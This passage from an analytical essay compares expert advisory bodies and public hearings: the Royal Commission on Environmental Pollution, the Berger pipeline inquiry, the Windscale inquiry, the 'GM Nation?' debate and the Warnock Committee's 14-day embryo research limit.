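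The exchanges that followed came closer to agreed facts than anything in the Canadian case. Arthur Palmer, a Labour member, feared that the new machinery would hold back the nuclear industry, and noted that the report seemed to accept a much larger programme than the existing one. Leo Abse, also Labour, concluded from the same report that a plutonium economy would require severe limits on civil liberties. The Conservative Michael Heseltine wanted an early debate, and the Liberal Stephen Ross broadly welcomed the government's response. Palmer called parts of the report ambiguous and occasionally contradictory, but nobody accused the commission's members of bias. Flowers's background probably helped, since a nuclear physicist had no obvious motive to exaggerate the dangers of nuclear power.

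Britain never built a commercial fast reactor, probably more because of high costs and cheap uranium than because of the report. But the commission had at least got ministers to treat waste as a condition of expansion rather than something to sort out afterwards.

#### Engineered organisms, 1989

In May 1988 members of Parliament asked whether the government would tighten the rules on releasing genetically engineered micro-organisms, and whether each release should have a public hearing and an independent scientific review. The minister replied that the pollution commission was studying the subject and that the government would consider what changes were needed (Hansard, 1988). This reply may well have been both a sign of respect for expert advice and a convenient way to avoid answering.

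The commission published its *Thirteenth report* (1989) the following year. According to Hansard (1989), by October ministers were considering stronger environmental controls in light of the report and replies to their own consultation paper. Parliament then made releases subject to government consent in the Environmental Protection Act 1990. The commission can't take all the credit, because the European Community adopted a directive on the same subject that year. Lawton and colleagues say that a government reply normally took less than a year, but the formal *Government response to the thirteenth report of the Royal Commission* (1993) came about four years after the report, which by then had already had most of its effect.

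Without waiting for the reply, the commissioners published their *Fourteenth report* (1991), which set out GENHAZ, a system for examining proposals to release modified organisms. They had moved from asking whether the country needed controls to working out how an assessor might look for hazards in a particular proposal. The government welcomed GENHAZ and passed it to officials for study.

#### Novel materials, 2008

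The commission began studying novel materials in 2006. Its study covered industrial uses of unfamiliar elements, new uses of familiar ones, and nanoparticles, which are so small that a substance in this form can behave differently than it does in bulk. Lawton and colleagues compared the subject to genetic engineering in the 1980s, because companies were quickly finding uses for these materials and only rudimentary rules existed.

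The 2008 report concentrated on nanomaterials. The commission found no evidence of actual harm to people or the environment, but thought that testing was falling behind invention. It recommended more research and more adaptable regulation, not a moratorium. Of the three reports, this had the least visible effect on policy. No separate British law on nanomaterials followed, and within three years the commission no longer existed, so its members never returned to the subject as they had with GENHAZ.

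### Slow influence

Susan Owens, who sat on the commission from 1998 to 2008, wrote its history in *Knowledge, Policy, and Expertise* (2015). Fisher's review of the book, *The Enigma of Expertise*, lists the four accounts of expert advice that Owens considers. In the simplest, experts supply facts and ministers act on them. In a more cynical account, politicians use advice to argue for what they already want, which fairly describes what Mulroney did with the Macdonald report. In the third, advice gradually changes how people think about a problem. In the fourth, advisers and officials work out together where science ends and policy begins. Owens found a combination of the last two the most promising. Fisher thought the framework was not very robust, but that a neater one would have been less honest.

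The commission's record fits the idea of gradual change. In 1976 its members proposed a single, integrated system of pollution control. The government found this too radical, but by 2006 Britain had essentially adopted it. In 2000 they proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, which later became a government goal. Occasionally the effect was quick, as in 1983, when ministers reversed their position and supported unleaded petrol because of a report on lead. These examples come from Lawton and colleagues, and their account is a friendly one, since Lawton then chaired the commission and Owens was a member. Ideas like integrated control also had other supporters, so nobody can say exactly how much the commission contributed.

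The commission had less influence when its remedies would have directly affected voters. Up to 2006, governments had failed to answer only two of its reports, one on transport in 1994 and one on aviation in 2002. Lawton and colleagues suggest that any government finds it harder to deal with how people live and what they consume than with pollution from production.

The coalition government abolished the commission in 2011, a year after taking office, as part of a wider closure of public bodies that the press called a "bonfire of the quangos". Fisher notes that Owens gives a more nuanced account than that phrase implies. Even so, the government wanted fewer advisers and abolished the commission despite its forty years of well-regarded reports.

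### One large programme or a standing body

The two models differ less in speed than one might expect. Macdonald's commissioners started from scratch and covered the whole economy in just under three years. The pollution commission produced 33 reports in about 41 years, or one every fifteen months, but each covered a much narrower subject, and the study of novel materials took around two years. A standing body can start sooner because it already has members, staff and a way of working, and it can take up a subject without waiting for ministers to notice it. A temporary commission can hire far more researchers once it is running, though Macdonald's commissioners could not absorb most of what their researchers produced.

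The difference in institutional memory is larger. Members of the pollution commission could return to engineered organisms two years after reporting on them, and their successors could draw on that experience when they considered nanoparticles. This is closer to the continuous scrutiny Collingridge wanted than anything a single inquiry can offer. After 1985, all that remained of the Macdonald Commission was its published volumes and Macdonald himself, who travelled the country promoting the report. When the government wanted to reform unemployment insurance, a major theme of his report, it appointed another commission.

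The two commissions' independence is harder to compare. The pollution commission chose its own questions, which Macdonald's could not, and its members represented only themselves. But a standing body needs the government to renew its budget and appoint its next members, so it may avoid subjects that would annoy ministers. The reports on transport and aviation suggest that the pollution commission mostly didn't. A temporary commission will close anyway, so its members have less to fear from the government that appointed them. They may have more to fear from their own chair, because with a single programme, one set of research directors and one final report, a small group can settle the outcome early, and different members can't correct it in a later report.

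## What public hearings add

The Macdonald Commission held hearings across Canada and then mostly followed its economists. One reason for commissioners to hold hearings as well as read research is that some of the knowledge they need belongs to people who never write studies. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep for what ministers thought would be a few weeks. Their scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which hold on to it. In the peaty soils of the hills it kept passing into the grass, and the restrictions lasted for years. The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, studied how the sheep farmers responded to the official advice. The farmers knew a great deal about their land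 and flocks that the scientists had not asked about. Researchers already accepted that people's response to scientific advice depends mainly on how far they trust the institutions giving it. Wynne added that this trust depends on people's social relationships and identities.

A hearing lets opponents question an expert in public, which a printed study does not allow. It also shows objectors that someone with authority has listened to them, which may make it easier for them to accept a decision they dislike. The transcript lets anyone check later whether the commissioners ignored inconvenient testimony.

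Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) point out in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that when the science is uncertain, an expert's advice rests partly on the expert's own values, which have no more inherent validity than anyone else's. They make this point in criticising the "deficit model", in which people oppose official policy only because they don't know the technical facts. Some officials apply this model to hearings, which they see mainly as a chance to educate the public.

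How much a hearing achieves depends on its form. In a courtroom hearing, each party calls witnesses and the other parties' lawyers cross-examine them. In a community hearing, the commissioners travel to the people affected, who speak in their own way and usually face no cross-examination. In an open public debate, the organisers hold meetings open to anyone and collect people's opinions, but nobody sits as a judge.

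### The Berger Inquiry

Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, combined courtroom and community hearings. In the early 1970s two groups of companies, Arctic Gas and Foothills, wanted to build a pipeline along the Mackenzie River to carry Arctic natural gas to southern markets. Arctic Gas also wanted to bring gas from Alaska across the northern Yukon. In March 1974 the Canadian government asked Berger to recommend the terms and conditions for any right-of-way it might grant, a task that, read literally, did not include advising on whether to build a pipeline.

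*Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (1977), Berger's report from the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry, describes how he conducted the hearings. He began with preliminary hearings at which the parties argued about the inquiry's scope and procedure. The formal hearings opened in Yellowknife in March 1975. About 300 experts testified on engineering, wildlife, and northern society and economy, and lawyers for the other participants cross-examined them. Between April 1975 and August 1976, Berger also visited all 35 communities in the region and heard almost 1,000 people. Many spoke Indigenous languages, and interpreters translated as they spoke. He then held hearings in ten cities from Vancouver to Halifax because so many southerners had written to him. The transcripts fill 204 volumes for the formal hearings and 77 for the community hearings.

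UBC's web page *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* puts the inquiry's cost at 5.3 million Canadian dollars and the number of full participants at fourteen. They included the companies, Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and northern businesses. Ministers gave the participants other than the companies money to take part. Without it, those participants could not have afforded lawyers and engineers, as the companies could.

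Radio and television carried the hearings to people who could not attend. Indigenous broadcasters working with the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, filed daily reports in seven languages, according to *The Inquiry Film* from the SRRB, a wildlife board in the region. Trappers could hear what the engineers had claimed in Yellowknife before Berger reached their villages.

Berger learned different things from the two kinds of hearing. In Yellowknife, the engineers had to explain how they would deal with frost heave. They planned to chill the gas so that the buried pipe would not thaw the permafrost. But where the pipe crossed unfrozen ground, it would freeze the surrounding soil, which could then swell and damage the pipe. The companies were still making fundamental changes to their solution during the inquiry, and Berger concluded that the government should not give unqualified approval until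 they had a convincing one.

In the villages, Berger found that hunting, fishing and trapping contributed far more to people's livelihoods than southerners had assumed. He could also check whether leaders represented the people they claimed to speak for. Indigenous organisations opposed any pipeline before the government had settled their land claims, while the Territorial Council, which claimed to represent all northerners, supported one. Some people alleged that the Indigenous leaders did not represent ordinary villagers. Berger asked the villagers and found them almost unanimously against building the pipeline. Someone who wanted a pipeline job might have kept quiet in front of the neighbours, but the village meetings were still much better evidence than the rival claims of two sets of leaders.

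Some witnesses raised the possibility of violence. At Fort McPherson, Philip Blake said that his people would never start violence but might blow up the pipeline if the government forced it on them. Berger thought hard about whether to print such statements. He printed them but stressed that his recommendations did not depend on them.

### The ten-year postponement

Berger recommended a permanent ban on pipelines across the northern Yukon, because a pipeline there would ruin the calving grounds of a caribou herd of 110,000 animals. He thought a pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley was environmentally feasible but wanted the government to postpone it for ten years while settling Indigenous claims. Once construction began, he argued, the shift towards oil and gas would become "inexorable", and a promise to rebuild the hunting economy would be worthless. This is very close to what Collingridge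 would soon call entrenchment. Berger answered the question in his terms of reference in a second volume, about the conditions for a future pipeline, but only after explaining why the government should not build one yet.

The first volume of Berger's report reached Parliament in May 1977. The second volume, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (Berger, 1977), records that the National Energy Board, the federal regulator, reached similar conclusions in July and that Canada and the United States then agreed on a different route, along the Alaska Highway. NiCHE's *MVPI@50* (2025), part of an anniversary series by environmental historians, says Berger's report all but ended the Arctic Gas proposal and gave the board its reasons for rejecting it.

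Berger probably deserves much of that credit, but he was also lucky. The Alaska Highway route let ministers reject Arctic Gas without denying the Americans their gas, and drilling in the Mackenzie Delta had so far been disappointing. Nobody built the northern part of the Alaska Highway pipeline either. The Inuvialuit of the delta signed a land-claims agreement in 1984 and the Gwich'in in 1992, while other groups took longer, so ten years was an optimistic estimate for settling the claims.

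Berger's methods outlasted his postponement. IsumaTV's *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry* reports that later environmental assessments in Canada also held hearings in northern communities, hired interpreters and paid participants, though with narrower mandates. But funding has been tight. Park's *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding* reports that when companies revived the idea of a Mackenzie pipeline, government agencies gave 19 groups a total of 380,000 dollars, about a tenth of what 36 groups had requested. An environmental coalition that wanted almost 80,000 dollars got 15,000, which one of its members said was too little to review thousands of pages of technical documents. For a later hearing on the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, the National Energy Board's *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing* lists 95 applicants who requested a total of over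 24 million dollars and 72 who were offered a total of about 3.1 million.

The drawback of participant funding is that whoever distributes the money decides which objectors can afford a lawyer, but without it only parties with large enough budgets of their own could hire one.

### The Windscale Inquiry

In June 1977, five weeks after Berger's first volume reached the Canadian Parliament, Mr Justice Parker, an English judge, opened an inquiry with no community hearings and no funding for objectors. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant called THORP at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast. THORP would reprocess spent reactor fuel, separating the plutonium and unused uranium from the waste. The application fell under ordinary planning law, but Peter Shore, the minister who had just responded to the Flowers report on nuclear power, took the decision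 away from the local councils and appointed Parker to hold the inquiry. Two scientific assessors sat with him, an expert on radiation protection and an engineer who had worked on pollution.

Parker held 100 days of hearings in Whitehaven, near the site. In *The Windscale Inquiry*, Parker (1978) reduced the case to three questions: whether Britain should reprocess this kind of fuel at all; if so, whether it should do so at Windscale; and whether the plant should be twice the size Britain needed, so that it could also take foreign fuel. BNFL and the objectors called 146 witnesses in all and cross-examined each other's. Unusually for a planning inquiry, Parker made everyone testify on oath, partly because the objectors did not trust BNFL's statements.

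This procedure worked well on some questions. Many local people hoped THORP would reduce unemployment, and objectors wanted to show that it would not. Parker pressed the parties to agree on what they could. They failed to agree on a forecast but accepted many facts. He ended up with an estimate that only about 165 of THORP's 1,000 permanent jobs would go to unemployed local people and school leavers over ten years. A witness for Friends of the Earth's local branch accepted that this was a benefit, though a very small one, and BNFL agreed that the jobs could not justify any exceptional risk.

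Cross-examination also produced a concession from the other side. Dr Bowen, a witness for the government of the Isle of Man, thought Windscale was an inherently bad site because its discharges went into the half-enclosed Irish Sea. But he agreed that 25 years of records on those discharges were a strong argument for using the site anyway.

Parker ordered tests during the hearings to add to the evidence the parties brought him. Scientists sampled the air in the village of Ravenglass for a month, and residents who ate fish from near the site had the caesium in their bodies measured. When BNFL was unreasonably reluctant to hand over information, he made the company supply it.

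In his report of January 1978, he answered yes to all three questions and recommended that the government give permission "without delay". He thought spent fuel would otherwise pile up, and that throwing it away would waste energy and leave future generations with more plutonium to guard. He also recommended permanent radiation monitoring for local people and repeated the pollution commission's call for a single inspectorate to control radioactive discharges. Greenhalgh's *After Parker* places the report in a series that included two public debates before the inquiry and two House of Commons debates after it. The government then let BNFL go ahead. THORP started work in 1994 and closed in 2018, by which time Britain had no fast reactors to use the plutonium.

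### Facts and values at Windscale

Many objectors felt cheated by the report. *Windscale Report*, an article in an American journal of science and public affairs, called it a "heavy-handed nuclear apologia" that bore little relation to what witnesses had said. That goes too far, since the report discusses the objectors' evidence at length, but they did lose on nearly every important point.

Wynne's deeper criticism, in *Rationality and Ritual*, is that the procedure treated a dispute over values as one over facts. A court assumes there is a truth to find and that testing the evidence will reveal it. Many objectors cared less about any single fact than about where reprocessing would lead and whether they could trust the institutions in charge of it. Parker split these worries into separate questions about radiation doses, costs and accidents, and once he had answered each one, there seemed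 to be nothing left to object to. Wynne therefore saw the inquiry as partly a ritual, as Ashforth saw South Africa's commissions.

An annex to Parker's report gives some support to Wynne's argument. It estimates that radiation from THORP would cause about 2.2 fatal cancers for each year the plant ran, or 0.9 if BNFL captured the radioactive krypton gas. The calculation multiplies the sum of everyone's individual doses, 21,900 man-rem, by a risk of one death per 10,000 man-rem. Parker called the risk from these emissions "very small". Scientists can dispute both numbers, as several did at Windscale. But neither cross-examination nor an expert in radiation can settle whether recovering plutonium and uranium justifies two deaths a year.

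Parker also came close to the deficit model. He blamed much of the public's anxiety on a lack of information that was easy to understand, and he thought many of the fears were unfounded. But he added that the fears were real and that he had to take them into account.

There is still a good case for Parker's approach. A planning inquiry has to end with advice on a particular application, and a judge can't rule on vague unease about the nuclear industry. Parker did consider the wider issues, and his report has whole chapters on nuclear weapons, terrorism and civil liberties. When one group of objectors said he should have investigated rather than just overseen the arguments, he could point to the tests he had ordered. The courtroom procedure also let objectors question the nuclear industry's managers on oath and see its documents, which the industry rarely allowed. By Parker's account, much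 of their suspicion of BNFL faded during the hearings.

Another defence of the report is that nobody elected Parker. A judge who decided how much risk Britain should accept for the sake of its energy supply would be claiming an authority that belongs to Parliament, which did debate the plant before it went ahead. This seems right, but it also counts against the report. If Parliament was to weigh the values, Parker should have told members which of his conclusions depended on a judgement they might not share, but he gave them a single answer and urged them to hurry.

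Parker agreed that BNFL had far more money than the objectors and that presenting a full case against the plant was in the public interest. The objectors managed to present one between them, but some doubted that they could afford to do it again when the government proposed a commercial fast reactor. He thought ministers should consider the problem but did not propose a solution.

### "GM Nation?"

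A quarter of a century later, the British government tried an open public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, which had already caused years of controversy. Shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, and campaigners had destroyed crops in the government's field trials. An advisory commission with members from several sides of the argument recommended a national debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Ministers agreed and, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, promised to take lay people's views into account alongside those of their expert advisers.

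The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, describe how it worked. An independent board with members from across the spectrum of opinion oversaw it. Before deciding what to discuss, the board held nine workshops, eight of them with ordinary people, to find out how the public saw the issues. There were six large national and regional meetings, about 40 run mostly by local authorities, and more than 600 organised by local groups. About 20,000 people took part. Anyone could also complete a questionnaire on paper or online, and 36,553 people did.

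*Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. It also reports that 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The board knew that people who attend an evening meeting about crops are not typical of the public, so it set up ten "narrow-but-deep" groups as a check. Recruiters chose the 77 members to reflect the population. The Open University notes that the organisers excluded anyone with significant prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries, and they filled in the same questionnaire before and after. The board reported that they started out less hostile and less certain than the people at the open meetings.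 As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones, but also more worried about most of the risks.

The independent evaluators followed the debate from the inside for a year. They called it an important experiment in public engagement but concluded that it had overstated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). A House of Commons committee was harsher. Its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), called the exercise "an opportunity missed" because it had mainly reached people who already held views. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting a far too tight deadline. The government had also published its economic and scientific reviews and the field-trial results too late for people to use them in the debate.

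The exercise still had some value. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes its official aim, which included telling the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views". Self-selected participants can do that quite well, because together they will raise most of people's concerns. But they can't show how many people share each concern, even though the questionnaire percentages looked very much like a vote. The 77 people in the separate groups were too few to show this either. A large opinion survey could have done so. If the organisers wanted considered judgements, they could have chosen people by lot, as South Australia later did for its citizens' jury on nuclear waste.

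One of the board's own tests of success was whether its report affected the government, but this is hard to establish. In March 2004 ministers rejected GM beet and oilseed rape but conditionally approved one type of maize, largely because the field trials had found that growing the beet and rape harmed wildlife and growing the maize did not. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks.

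### Which disagreements hearings reduce

Hearings are best at reducing disputes that a witness or a test can resolve before the inquiry ends. The parties to Parker's inquiry never agreed on a jobs forecast, but they accepted enough of the facts to shorten the argument considerably. After Berger's tour, it was hard to claim that Indigenous leaders had invented their people's opposition. Hearings can also reduce the suspicion that a company is hiding something, if the inquiry's head can demand documents and the company's opponents can afford to read them.

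Public hearings do less to settle disputes about facts that will stay uncertain for decades, such as the effects of very low doses of radiation. Cross-examination may show that an expert is less certain than she sounded, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty, and each side can leave thinking that the other's expert performed badly.

Public hearings often sharpen disputes over whether a technology should exist or who should control the land it needs. People who state a position in front of neighbours and reporters find it hard to back down, and an adversarial procedure rewards lawyers for widening a disagreement. Hearing other people's objections can also turn mild unease into firm opposition. Something like this may have happened in the narrow-but-deep groups, although the newspapers their members were reading could also have influenced them.

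A commission that needs agreement on values therefore has to reach it some other way, probably through its members' private discussions. But sharper disagreement can still be useful to a government. Canadian ministers learned how strongly people in the Mackenzie Valley felt before pipeline construction began, when postponing the project was still fairly cheap.

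## Turning moral disagreement into a legal limit: the Warnock Committee

The Warnock Committee had to advise the British government on whether to let scientists experiment on human embryos, a question that research and testimony could not settle. Its members never agreed on the answer, but they signed a single report in 1984, and Parliament passed an act based on it in 1990.

### From the first IVF baby to the report

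Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978. According to the article *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, excitement over her birth gave way to a more critical view of IVF. One worry concerned spare embryos, because IVF often produces more embryos than doctors transfer to the womb and nobody had decided whether scientists could study the rest. British law gave some protection to an embryo inside a woman's body but had not addressed embryos in a dish.

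In July 1982 ministers appointed a committee to consider the new techniques and "what policies and safeguards should be applied", a phrase that Canada's government reused for its own commission seven years later. It was a departmental committee, not a royal commission, and it relied on staff from the health department. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and the 15 other members included six doctors, three people from the legal profession, two social workers, a theologian and one research embryologist, Anne McLaren.

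The members took evidence from organisations as different as the British Medical Association and a committee of Catholic bishops, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. They treated abortion as outside their terms of reference, which probably helped, since people who disagreed about it did not have to argue about it again before discussing embryos.

The Warnock Committee published its report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984), usually called the Warnock Report, made 64 recommendations.

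### A law people could live with

Much of the public argument was about when human life, or a human person, begins. The committee's members declined to answer this because they thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements, even though the question looked purely factual. They asked instead how it was right to treat an embryo and how the law should regulate that treatment.

The foreword to the Warnock Report explains the committee's reasoning. People's moral feelings about embryos differed widely, and nobody could prove one set correct. But the evidence showed that people generally wanted some limits, though they disagreed about where to put them. A law can set limits without stating the whole of morality, because anyone with stricter views remains free to live by them. A couple who object to IVF, for instance, can refuse it where it is legal. So the members tried to recommend a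 law for a society that everyone could "praise and admire", even if each person would have changed some details.

The members also refused to decide the matter by adding up benefits and harms. They argued that even if someone could do the sum, people might still find a procedure unacceptable whatever good it did.

The weakness of this approach is that someone who thinks an embryo has the same right to life as a child cannot regard research on it as a detail. When the House of Lords debated the report in October 1984, the Marquess of Reading argued that everything depended on the nature of the embryo, as Hansard records. Lord Rawlinson called the report "defective" for avoiding the basic moral principle. They had a point, because a law that lets scientists destroy embryos implies that an embryo is not a person with a full right to life, whether or not its drafters admit it.

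The committee needed a rule that fitted many moral theories, not all of them. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a range of views between treating the embryo as a full human being and treating it as only a collection of cells. People who think the embryo gains moral status gradually as it develops can accept research at an early stage and oppose it later, and so can people who are unsure. All 16 members agreed that a human embryo should have a special status and some legal protection, but they disagreed about how much.

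### Why 14 days

The members conceded that there was no biological cut-off, because development is continuous and no single stage matters more than the others. They still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and their witnesses had proposed several.

| Proposed limit | Approximate day | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of implantation in the womb | 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
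| End of implantation | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| A fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Start of early neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | Those who thought only pain mattered |

The committee set the limit at 14 days. Its main biological reason was the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that appears on about the fifteenth day and marks where the body of the embryo will form. Sometimes two streaks form, and this is the last point at which identical twins can arise. Before then, it is hard to call the embryo one particular individual, since it may still become two. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay* credits much of the scientific argument to McLaren's advice. The limit was also close to what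 those who wanted it set at the end of implantation had asked for.

*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* traces the 14-day limit to an American government ethics board, which proposed it in 1979. The article adds that scientists at the time struggled to keep embryos alive in the laboratory at all, and that 14 days seemed more than enough. So in 1984 the limit banned work that worried the public but that nobody could yet do. Researchers gave up almost nothing, which must have made agreement much easier.

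A limit set in days is also easy to enforce. An inspector needs only the date of fertilisation and the laboratory's records, whereas a limit based on the ability to feel pain would have required an expert opinion every time. Numerical thresholds in AI law are appealing for a similar reason.

The committee paired this limit with a licensing body, which it considered by far its most urgent recommendation. The body would be independent of the government and of research institutions, and would have a lay chair, many lay members and its own inspectors. It would license research one project at a time, and applicants would have to explain why they needed human embryos and roughly how many. It would have no power to extend the 14 days, because the committee wanted Parliament to make research beyond that point a crime. Scientists would get legal permission to work, and people who distrusted them would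 get outside supervision and a limit that only Parliament could change.

### Sixteen signatures and three dissents

Eight of the 16 members added their names to at least one of three published dissents.

Two committee members, Wendy Greengross and David Davies, dissented on surrogacy. The majority wanted to make it a crime to run a surrogacy agency, even a non-profit one. Greengross and Davies replied that some couples would seek surrogates regardless of the law, and would then have no medical support or counselling. They wanted the new licensing body to be able to approve non-profit agencies.

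Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all research on embryos. They accepted that the start of personhood was a matter for decision rather than a fact to discover, but they thought the embryo deserved protection before that point because it could become a person. Unlike an egg or a sperm alone, an embryo will develop into a person in the right environment. They argued that it was wrong to create something with this potential and then deliberately destroy it, even to relieve infertility. Doctors could still improve IVF, they said, through animal research and by learning from each treatment attempt, as heart surgeons had done with transplants.

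The three also predicted that limited permission would expand. They expected that doctors would collect more eggs and make more embryos than their patients needed, so that "spare" would become a euphemism for embryos made deliberately, and that scientists would press for a longer time limit.

Greengross also joined Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson and N. Edwards in a dissent that accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. They argued that if an embryo has a special status, nobody should create one while denying it any chance of implantation. The majority answered that a spare embryo had no chance of implantation either, so its origin made no moral difference. A ban would also rule out research on fertilisation itself, including studies of whether doctors could safely use frozen eggs.

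The signatures on the Warnock Report's dissents imply that members favoured allowing some embryo research by 13 to 3, but creating embryos for research by only 9 to 7. The report says "a majority" in both cases.

Publishing the dissents helped the committee agree on everything else. Members who lost on one question could record their objections and still sign the report, so nobody had to resign or block the work. Warnock also didn't need to find wording vague enough for all 16 members to accept, as the chair of a German Enquete commission might have had to. Readers could also see how much the members agreed on. Those who opposed all research still wanted a licensing body to supervise the handling of embryos, and the two who dissented on surrogacy wanted to give that body more responsibilities.

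A published dissent has the disadvantage of giving the report's opponents an alternative backed by respected people. Parliament acted on surrogacy first. In 1985 it banned commercial agencies but left non-profit ones legal, which was closer to what Greengross and Davies wanted than to the majority's proposal. The three members' opposition to embryo research had far more support in Parliament than on the committee.

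### Powell's bill and the scientists' campaign

*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reconstructs the next six years from parliamentary debates, private papers and interviews. Martin Johnson was one of the scientists who started the campaign for research, so he may be inclined to think the campaign mattered, but the private papers include those of his opponents.

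Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates, in October and November 1984, were firmly against embryo research. One peer called it murder in a moral sense. On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban creating or using human embryos for any purpose except helping a particular woman become pregnant. This was close to what the committee's three opponents of research had recommended. On 15 February 1985 the Commons backed the bill by 238 votes to 66. Its opponents then used parliamentary procedure to run out the time available for it, and it never became law.

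The Medical Research Council, which funded much of the research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had meanwhile begun planning to regulate themselves. The college's president, Malcolm Macnaughton, had sat on the Warnock Committee and was alarmed by the debate in the Lords. Officials at the council also heard that Norman Fowler, the social services secretary, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and might ask for voluntary controls. In 1985 the two organisations set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority, renamed the Interim Licensing Authority in 1989. It had lay members, visited clinics and approved research within the 14-day limit, but had no legal powers. It let politicians see how a licensing body would work before they had to vote on one.

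Three Cambridge researchers, Peter Braude, Hester Pratt and Johnson, began writing to MPs and newspapers in late 1984. A ban would have stopped much of a five-year programme they had just started. Macnaughton and McLaren joined the lobbying, and in November 1985 the campaigners formed a group called Progress, which won the support of several disability charities.

Progress increasingly argued that research would help to prevent genetic disease. Scientists hoped to take a cell from an IVF embryo, test it for an inherited disorder and transfer only healthy embryos to the womb. In a poll in April 1985, 32% of people supported embryo research, but 51% did when asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases. Campaigners learned from this which argument to use. The briefing that Progress sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap".

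The argument also divided opponents of embryo research. Powell wanted to ban research but approved of testing embryos. An anti-abortion lawyers' association withdrew its support for his bill because it would have let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects. Pro-research campaigners pointed out that nobody could develop the tests without the research.

The Warnock Report's two paragraphs on embryo testing, which McLaren drafted, said it was unlikely to be feasible for some considerable time. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that it was "just around the corner". They may have promised too much, as it took another five years.

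### The 1990 Act

The government consulted again in 1986 and published its plans in 1987. Its eventual bill contained alternative clauses, one permitting embryo research and one banning it, and MPs could vote without instructions from their parties. The Lords chose to permit research in February 1990, by 234 votes to 80. In April the Commons did the same, by 364 to 193. Five days before the Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London had announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing.

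The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license clinics and research, and it made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. It also let scientists create embryos for research under licence, the point on which the committee had split 9 to 7.

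### The committee, the campaign or the delay

The 1985 vote is strong evidence that the committee had not persuaded Parliament. If the government had brought in a bill that winter, MPs might well have banned the research the committee wanted to permit. Later events must have changed the result.

The campaign is the obvious explanation, but the argument about genetic disease can't have been enough by itself. Theodosiou and Johnson found that 10 of the 11 MPs who spoke for research in the February 1985 debate had already used it, and their side lost heavily. Winston believed that his team's announcement had decisively changed parliamentary opinion. It may have won over some MPs, but the Lords had voted for research by almost three to one two months before it.

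Fewer MPs seem to have changed their minds than the margins imply. Between 1985 and 1990 the Commons vote against research fell only from 238 to 193, while the vote for it rose from 66 to 364. The 1985 vote, on Powell's bill, took place on a Friday, when many MPs are away in their constituencies, and there was a general election in 1987. Much of the increase therefore probably came from MPs who had not voted in 1985. The campaigners' main achievement may have been to give these MPs a reason to vote and a position they could defend to their constituents.

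The delay gave the campaigners time to organise and the voluntary authority several years to build a record. But delay doesn't automatically favour one side. Canada took even longer to legislate after its commission reported, and the main women's groups that had asked for the commission did not campaign for its report.

The campaign probably did the most to win the vote, and the delay made the campaign possible. The committee determined what MPs were voting on. Without its report, they would have had to choose between a ban and leaving scientists to regulate themselves, and the second option would have been hard to defend. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in clinics that test embryos, describes the creation of the licensing authority as crucial to passing the Act, because it made scientists publicly accountable. Two of the campaign's lobbyists also came from the committee.

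### Whether the number was arbitrary

Critics have often called the 14-day limit arbitrary. An embryo changes only slightly between day 13 and day 15, and the committee itself said that no stage of development stood out. The appearance of the primitive streak may show when an embryo becomes an individual, but this does not answer people who object to destroying a potential person, because their objection applies just as strongly on day one.

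Warnock admitted that the choice was arbitrary in one sense. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her reply that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep and examine records. But she denied that the committee had drawn the number "out of a hat". *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* says the limit was not arbitrary at all, because of the primitive streak.

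Warnock's answer is better. Any exact limit on a continuous process is partly arbitrary, as a voting age is. Having a clear limit mattered more than the exact day, and 13 or 15 days would have worked equally well. The committee had to justify only the approximate range, and it had reasons for that. A much earlier limit would have prevented useful research, and a much later one would have allowed scientists to study embryos with the beginnings of a nervous system.

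### Proposals to extend the limit

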